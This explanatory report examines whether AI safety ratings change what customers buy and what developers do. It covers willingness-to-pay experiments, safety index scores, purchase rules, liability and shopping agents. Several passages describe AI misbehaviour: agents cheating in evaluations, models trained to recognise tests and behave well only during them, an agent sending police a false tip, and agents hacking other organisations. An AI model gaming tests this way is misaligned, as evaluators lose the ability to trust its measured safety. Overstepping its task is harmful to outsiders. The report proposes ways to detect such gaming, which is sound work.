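No published study seems to compare AI sales or usage before and after the release of a safety index. Press coverage shows that the grades reached some business readers, but not what those readers did in response. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advised them to use the index to judge a supplier's governance, not to rank products, and to ask suppliers for current test results.

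The July 2026 index offered one chance for such a study, because OpenAI's grade fell although its score had barely changed. A researcher could compare OpenAI's usage with its rivals' before and after the downgrade, much as Duong and Scott did with cars that lost an award. But the effect of one company's downgrade would be hard to separate from other changes in the market. For example, usage of the leading American models on OpenRouter rose by almost 30 percent in one week of November.

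## Do people in experiments give up money or performance for safer AI?

Researchers can separate the effect of a safety rating from other changes in the market by showing the rating to randomly chosen people, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether they choose differently. The experiments so far suggest that people will pay a little to keep an AI system from harming them. But no published experiment seems to have offered people a choice between a more capable model and a better-aligned one, or shown them real grades, such as the Future of Life Institute's, while they chose between chatbots.

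### Real money for a guarantee

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, gave 610 people a shopping task with real money at stake (50 coins were worth a dollar). Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI system that picked a basket worth 35. The data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants knew that the risk was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. In comparison groups, a lottery rather than a data leak could impose the same extra cost.

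When participants knew the exact risk, about half used the AI system, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the risk was vague, 56 percent of the lottery group used it, compared with 42 percent when a leak would expose their preferences and 34 percent when it would expose their age, gender and income. At a 30 percent risk, the AI basket was worth 26 coins on average (35 − 0.3 × 30), so refusing it meant giving up about 12 cents. People gave up a little money to avoid a leak, but only when they couldn't tell how likely it was. A precise rating might therefore reassure some customers instead of putting them off.

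Participants then bid up to 30 coins for a label guaranteeing that a second AI system would not leak their data. A computer drew a random price in the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. This gives people a reason to bid what the label is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good price.

People who had avoided the AI system bid 13.6 coins on average for the label, which was worth 15 coins to anyone who would otherwise take the standard basket. People who had used the system bid 17.7 on average, more than the maximum of 15 coins that the AI basket could add. They should have bid less, since they were willing to take the risk without the label. At a 30 percent risk, it saved them an average of 9 coins.

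Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for credible labels. The bids are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the average bid of 15 coins was also the midpoint of the permitted range, so random bids would have had the same average. Bids were also about as high in the lottery groups, which suggests that most people were paying to avoid losing money, whatever the cause of the loss. Privacy did seem to matter to people after a leak. Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who lost the lottery did not.

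A guarantee about one's own data is much easier to value than a grade for general safety. The guarantee removes the risk completely, and these participants knew what a leak would cost them. A better grade that only lowered the risk from 30 to 20 percent would save them 3 coins on average, instead of the 9 that the guarantee saves. Real safety grades don't come with such probabilities, so a buyer can't do this calculation. All the harm in the experiment also fell on the participant, whereas much of the harm that a safety grade covers falls on strangers.

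### What people say they would pay

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between products whose features vary at random, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports one with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

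Respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. None of the features concerned the model's safety. Some safety work may even put these users off, because it involves staff reading suspicious conversations, and human review is what they would pay most to avoid.

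Nobody had to buy a plan, so the amounts are probably too high. This tendency to promise more than one would pay is called hypothetical bias. In a conjoint experiment, it can arise because people pay less attention to a price they won't be charged. Suppose a feature adds 0.56 to a plan's score in the logit model and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.05. The feature is then worth 0.56/0.05, or $11.20 a month. If each dollar would subtract 0.10 when people actually had to pay, the feature is worth only $5.60 a month.

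More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Hypothetical bias explains at most part of that gap, since about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Still, Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy. Shoppers have also bought much less Fair Trade coffee than surveys suggested.

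Surveys can also understate demand. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots, from administrative help to romance. Respondents thought other people were more interested than they said they were themselves, and the gap was larger for the less popular uses. The researchers infer that embarrassment led people to understate their interest. But saying that one values safety makes a good impression, so surveys are more likely to exaggerate the demand for it.

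Trust may have more effect on whether people pay for AI than on how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined what people said they would pay for AI agents. People who trusted AI more were more likely to name a monthly price above zero, but among those who did, trust was not clearly related to the amount. If a good safety rating raised trust, it might bring in new customers without letting the developer charge more. But the finding about trust is only a correlation, and people who already like AI may both trust it and want to pay for it.

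### Certificates and traffic lights

Studies of trust labels for AI disagree. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels raised their trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Better ratings raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they said they would pay.

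Products without a label did about as well as those with a yellow light. A company that expected a red light would therefore do better unrated, much as sellers in earlier disclosure experiments gained from withholding information. The labels also had no effect on what participants thought of the brands, though participants saw each brand only once before rating it.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found much less. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. Some had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, which Germans know for its car inspections. Others had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, a stronger assurance than any test of a chatbot can give.

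| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant. With about 130 people in each group and investments ranging from nothing to €100,000, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of several thousand euros. The description of the certified adviser also warned that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, a warning few companies would put next to their own safety label.

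The difference in design may explain much of the disagreement. Pfeuffer's participants each saw all three colours and could compare them, while Tausch and colleagues showed each person a single adviser. A certificate means little to someone who doesn't know whether other products have one. Participants responded much more to results, changing their trust in the adviser substantially after hearing that it had made or lost money.

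The wording and source of a label matter too. Dorsch and Deroy (*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, 2024) gave 478 people guidelines that called car AI either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Calling it "trustworthy" made the technology seem more benevolent and easier to use, but did not significantly change how people judged specific situations. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (*Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and found that trust in an AI label depended heavily on the issuer's credibility.

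### A lower opinion of the same chatbot

A warning can change what people think of an AI system without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being, a plain notice that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

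The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and say they were less likely to use it again, but these changes were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). With a difference of 0.15, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would give a lower rating than one who didn't about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect.

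The warnings did not measurably change how right people thought they had been in the dispute or how willing they were to make amends. But the margins of error include a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, so the warnings could have weakened the chatbot's influence as much as they lowered trust in it.

Everyone used the same chatbot, so nobody could switch to a more honest one. A warning could lower a user's rating of a chatbot without changing which one they choose, for example if the rating falls from 6 to 5.8 out of 7 and the rival's is 5.5. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people tended to prefer flattering AI to systems that push back, so many users may not want a more honest chatbot.

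In the market, too, the more trusted assistant is not always the more used one. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both companies' assistants for trust, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT. But 58 percent of all respondents used ChatGPT as their main assistant, and only 7 percent used Claude. People who ranked both may not be typical users, but many of them evidently trust one assistant more and mainly use another.

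### Choosing between rated systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real choice between rated AI systems. Their 330 participants could hand decisions to one of ten systems and earned money for each correct answer, so a bad choice cost them money. When three of the ten systems were bad and participants saw no ratings, 32.1 percent of the decisions they handed over went to bad systems. Showing each system's accuracy cut that to 5.5 percent.

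When nine of the ten systems were bad, the same information cut the share of bad choices only from 92.2 to 84.5 percent. Most of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because three of the nine bad systems had high accuracy scores after doing well in tests but did poorly on new cases. Only one of the four systems with a high score was good, so someone who always followed the rating would still have picked a bad one three times in four. An alignment rating would have the same weakness if many models behaved well only when they recognised a test.

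This experiment shows that people use a rating that helps them earn more. The most accurate system was also the most profitable choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept lower earnings for safety.

### An experiment that would offer the choice

A better experiment would use real subscriptions and make participants give up money or performance to get the safer AI. Each participant could receive $40, try two AI agents on their own work for a week, then buy a month's access to one of them and keep the change. The more capable agent would cost $20, and the better-aligned one would cost $20, $25 or $30, chosen at random. For some participants, the prices could instead be equal and the better-aligned agent could have a lower usage limit, to measure how much performance they would give up.

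The two agents should come from the same developer, so that participants can't choose by brand. One could be faster, while the other used the same model with an additional check that made it less likely to cheat or take actions its user didn't want. Researchers would have to measure that difference first, because every rating they showed should be true. They would then randomly divide participants into four groups:

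| Group | Information about the two agents |
|---|---|
| A | Performance and price |
| B | The same, plus a letter grade for alignment |
| C | The same as A, plus how often each agent damaged its user's files in tests |
| D | The same as A, plus how often each agent harmed outsiders in tests |

Comparing A with B would show whether a grade changes purchases. Comparing C with D would show whether people pay to protect themselves, strangers or both, if the two kinds of harm were equally common and serious. If half of group A bought the safer agent, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent. Giving 6,400 people $40 each would cost $256,000.

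Bids could show more exactly how much money people would give up for safer AI. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. According to the instructions, the researchers would pick one assistant at random and sell the subscription only if the bid was high enough, at a price that the bid could not affect. Participants should also be able to refuse both agents, as in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered experiment on public and private assistants that includes the option "None". Without that option, researchers could not see whether a safety warning had put people off AI altogether.

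After the first month, participants should decide whether to renew with their own money. Some may choose the safer agent right after a researcher shows them a grade, then switch once its slower work starts to annoy them.

Even this experiment would make people pay more attention to safety than they normally do, just as laboratory studies exaggerated the effect of food labels. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could run a more realistic test by showing safety scores to a random half of its customers and comparing which models the two halves used over the next few months.

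## What could give AI safety ratings more effect?

Even if few customers would pay extra for safer AI, ratings could still change what developers do, much as Pennsylvania's surgeons improved after a report compared them with their peers.

### What developers changed after each index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) lists improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort". The institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish a full whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report concerns and how the company will protect those who do. It asked xAI to strengthen its draft safety framework (a plan for managing severe risks), and Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish one. It also asked all seven companies for a concrete plan to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

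A year later, companies had mostly made the easiest changes. Anthropic had published part of its whistleblowing policy, and the other three had published none. xAI had released a final safety framework, but Z.ai and DeepSeek still had none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling such AI.

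The index deserves at most part of the credit for Anthropic publishing its whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, had been campaigning for this since July 2025. California passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The EU's code of practice also gives publishing such a policy as an example of good practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

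Still, the Future of Life Institute's survey may have helped. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the survey to say it would soon share more of its whistleblowing policy publicly. Anthropic did so that December. OpenAI, which had published its policy in 2024 after a scandal over its exit agreements, later updated it. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggests that this could put pressure on other companies, so developers may respond to one another at least as much as to a grade.

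The scores show little lasting improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) provides the middle column:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
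| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

These editions are not strictly comparable because the institute changed some of the reviewers and indicators, and in 2026 it began to count safety incidents and military use. A company could therefore have lost points without becoming less careful.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July 2026, because xAI and Z.ai fell. Meta did some of what the institute had asked in December, such as answering the survey and testing its models more thoroughly. But the reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, and that change, rather than the index, could explain the improvement.

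xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It stopped answering the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its D in December evidently didn't shame it into doing better.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He pointed out that more than half the companies had taken part. But five had also answered in December, and answering improves a company's score.

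The institute could test its influence by publishing a random half of its recommendations for each company and keeping the rest sealed until the next edition. If companies adopted more of the published ones, that would suggest the index had some influence. With nine companies and about four recommendations each, only a large difference would be convincing.

### Pledges that cost too much to keep

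Four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

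The index's reviewers found that OpenAI had reserved the option to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently, that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its pledge, and that Meta had also backslid. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The reviewers liked other parts of its new policy, such as outside review of its risk reports, and a single grade combines strengths and weaknesses. Even a much lower grade would probably not have persuaded Anthropic to keep the pledge. A developer that pauses for a long time could lose its place among the leaders, and no evidence suggests that a better grade brings it much benefit. Ratings seem more likely to get companies to publish a policy than to give up a competitive advantage.

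### A simple mark where people choose

Few customers will look up a 120-page index before they pick a chatbot. App stores, cloud catalogues and the menus where users select a model would be much better places for a safety mark. Yelp's hygiene scores and Apple's privacy labels seem to have affected people who saw them while choosing.

An AI safety rating could be very simple, since a single pass mark did nearly as well as the best rating Vatter could design for Medicare plans. SIEPR also reports that new customers were about 20 percent more likely to choose a five-star plan than a two-star plan that cost them the same. It adds that insurers invested more when a change in the rating formula put their stars at risk.

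A pass mark can even give a seller more reason to improve than full information does. Suppose a developer can choose between two levels of safety:

| Safety level | Cost to the developer | Extra revenue if customers know the level | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | $3 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| High | $6 million | $10 million | $16 million |

With full information, the developer chooses moderate safety because it earns $5 million that way, compared with $4 million from high safety. But high safety has the larger net benefit, $10 million compared with $7 million. If customers see only a mark that requires high safety, and assume that any product without it is unsafe, moderate safety brings in nothing extra, so the developer chooses high safety.

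That assumption may not hold for AI. In Pfeuffer's experiment, products without a label did about as well as those with a middling one. An app store could solve this by labeling every other model "not passed" or "not tested", so that customers don't have to interpret a missing mark.

Companies also have to be able to meet the mark's standard. In July 2026, no company would have earned a mark that required a B in the institute's index, but six of the nine would have earned one that required a D-. A standard that one or two companies could meet within a year would probably do the most good, as long as the rater raised it later.

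A rating must also measure something customers value. Medicare's star ratings gave more weight to qualities that customers cared less about. Vatter estimated that this did so much harm that a subsidy for quality would have worked better, even if insurers had spent only five cents of every subsidy dollar on quality.

A mark based mainly on catastrophic risk could fail in the same way, because customers have little selfish reason to care about that risk. The mark could instead require a model to pass two tests, one for damage to its user and one for harm to others. Customers who wanted the first kind of protection would then pay for the second too. Developers would accept this only if the mark attracted enough customers to cover the cost of both.

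Vatter adds that whoever publishes a score should not have interests that conflict with those of consumers. Google sells AI models and runs an app store, so an independent rater should decide which models pass.

### Rules that keep low scorers out

A purchase gate, like the minimum security scores that some companies can require of suppliers, works even if most users never think about safety. Suppose a developer has 20 percent of a market, and buyers who account for 15 percent of all spending refuse to buy from it because of its grade. If it previously had 20 percent of those buyers' spending too, its market share falls by 3 percentage points. In the earlier example, a good rating that every buyer saw raised a 20 percent share by only 1.65 points.

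Governments already restrict which AI their staff can use, but mostly for reasons other than safety ratings. The DeepSeek bans, for example, were driven by worries about data. A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but it does not mention independent safety ratings. No government purchasing rule seems to require a minimum grade from any of the eight raters.

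Large buyers can also use their purchasing power against safety limits, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. So a purchasing requirement helps only if the person who writes it wants safer AI.

Today's scores may also be too imprecise for a strict cut-off. If a company bought only agents that cheated in less than 5 percent of Gray Swan's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass with 4.1 percent, but its true rate could be as high as 7.8 percent. The company could instead require the top of each agent's uncertainty range to be below 5 percent, which would give developers a reason to pay for larger tests.

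Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to a gate based on a company's grade or on tests of the model alone, but a less convincing one to a gate based on tests of the finished product, including any controls the business has added.

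Laws that require independent audits of AI developers may soon give buyers something better to ask for. Illinois has passed one, SB 315. A purchasing department could require a clean audit, much as it now asks software suppliers for a SOC 2 report.

### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability can give self-interested customers a financial reason to consider harm to strangers. In the earlier example, such a customer would pay only $2 extra for a system that cost $10 more and spared strangers $98 of expected harm. If courts made customers pay a little over 8 percent of the harm to strangers, the safer system would be worth the extra $10 to that customer. If the developer were liable instead, it would have to add the expected cost to its price or make the system safer. Customers could then choose the cheaper product without reading a rating, because prices would reflect expected harm.

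US politicians debated AI liability in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told her that existing law might be too weak, and that few precedents settle who has to pay when an agent causes harm. A model's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the customer who instructs it.

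Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

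Others favoured strict liability, which in many places already applies to the owners of dangerous animals such as tigers, however careful they are. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-weight AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer can't switch off a model that people have downloaded, so if it has to pay for any harm the model causes, it may stop releasing open-weight models. If a developer has to pay for the mistakes of a law firm that uses its model, it may prefer to sell legal advice itself.

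Liability also depends on somebody discovering the harm. Kahn describes how one of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic apparently found out months later, when it searched old logs. A company that expects to pay for every incident it finds has less reason to search. The White House responded by ordering developers to disclose known incidents immediately, but the order doesn't require them to look for unknown ones.

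Insurance could turn these distant risks into a yearly bill. Suppose a business uses an agent that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million claim, and a safer agent would halve that chance. Switching would cut expected claims from $20,000 to $10,000 a year. If the insurer passes on the saving, the business can pay up to $10,000 more a year for the safer agent without losing money, even if nobody there cares about safety. The insurer needs an accurate rating to set the premium, and it loses money if the rating is wrong.

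So far, insurers have also tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy includes such an exclusion has to bear the excluded losses itself or buy separate cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links cover to a certificate, which an AI agent earns by passing an audit against the company's own standard.

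Insurers lack the long record of claims for AI that let Marsh McLennan check cybersecurity scores against real attacks. Neither insurers nor developers could pay for a catastrophe. Insurers are therefore more likely to reward agents that don't delete files or leak data than to reward research on keeping control of far more capable AI.

### When AI agents do the shopping

An AI agent that chooses software for its user could read every safety score in seconds, and it might give the scores far more weight than a person would. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as agents in a simulated online shop, where each agent looked at two similar products and put one in its basket. The researchers varied prices, customer ratings and short advertising messages over more than 80,000 trials.

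A higher customer rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. With two products, an effect of 60 points means the higher-rated one is chosen about 80 percent of the time. Among thirty people who chose between the same products, the effect was only 5 points, which could have been chance.

If agents treated safety scores the way they treated customer ratings in the experiment, a developer with a slightly better score could win most of their business. But those ratings described how good the product was for the customers who rated it. Agents may care less about a score for harm to strangers, and newer models may behave differently.

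Because the agents responded to small differences in ratings almost as strongly as to large ones, their choices could also reward luck. If two models cheated in 4.1 and 4.5 percent of Gray Swan's runs, an agent might nearly always pick the first, although the difference is well within the margin of error. A rater could prevent this by giving the same grade to models that its tests can't reliably tell apart.

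But when products had equal ratings, price mattered much more. Llama 4 Maverick was 93 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper one. If every leading developer earned the same safety mark, agents would probably buy from whichever charged least.

Agents are also easy to influence. When prices and ratings were equal, messages such as "This product is a best seller!" shifted the choices of most models by 10 to 60 points. Calling a product the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, had the largest effect. A developer could exploit this by putting an invented safety award on its page. Agents should therefore get scores directly from the rater and ignore what sellers say about themselves.

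Users can override these tendencies. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that their user distrusted experts, the effect of expert recommendations almost disappeared. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations highly followed them nearly every time. A company could therefore use one instruction, such as "use only models that passed this test", to make a safety test a purchase requirement for every agent it runs. Agents told to save money instead would probably ignore safety just as consistently.

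### Rewards for looking safe

All of these measures make a good score more valuable, and so more tempting to fake. Suppose a developer could earn the same score by spending $10 million to make its agent cheat less, or $1 million to train it to recognise tests and behave well during them.

If a better score brings in $500,000, the developer neither improves safety nor fakes it. If it brings in $5 million, only faking is profitable. At $20 million, both are profitable, but faking still costs $9 million less. A moderate increase in the value of a score could therefore produce more deception and no more safety. The developer might not intend to deceive anyone, because training a model on tasks that resemble tests could teach it to recognise tests.

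Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A high enough chance of being caught makes faking unprofitable. If the developer has a 40 percent chance of being caught and would then lose $30 million in contracts, faking has an expected cost of $12 million, more than the $9 million it saves.

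Raters can change their tests, as the car-safety institute did when it found that some makers had reinforced only the driver's side. This is effective against developers who train for particular questions, and Gray Swan already keeps its questions private. But a model that can detect when it is being tested may also detect new tests.

Unannounced tests can make it harder for an AI agent to recognize that it is being tested. A rater could open an ordinary business account, give the agent weeks of real bookkeeping, and add a few tasks where it could cheat. This would cost much more than a standard benchmark, and the agent might still notice something odd about the added tasks.

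Incident data come from real use, so a model can't improve them by behaving well only in tests. But developers who monitor their agents carefully will find and report more incidents than those who don't. A rater could correct for this by secretly adding realistic fake incidents to a developer's logs. If the developer found 80 of 100 fake incidents and 40 real ones, the actual number of real incidents would be about 50. If a rival found 10 of 100 fake incidents and 20 real ones, its actual number would be about 200, although it had reported half as many.
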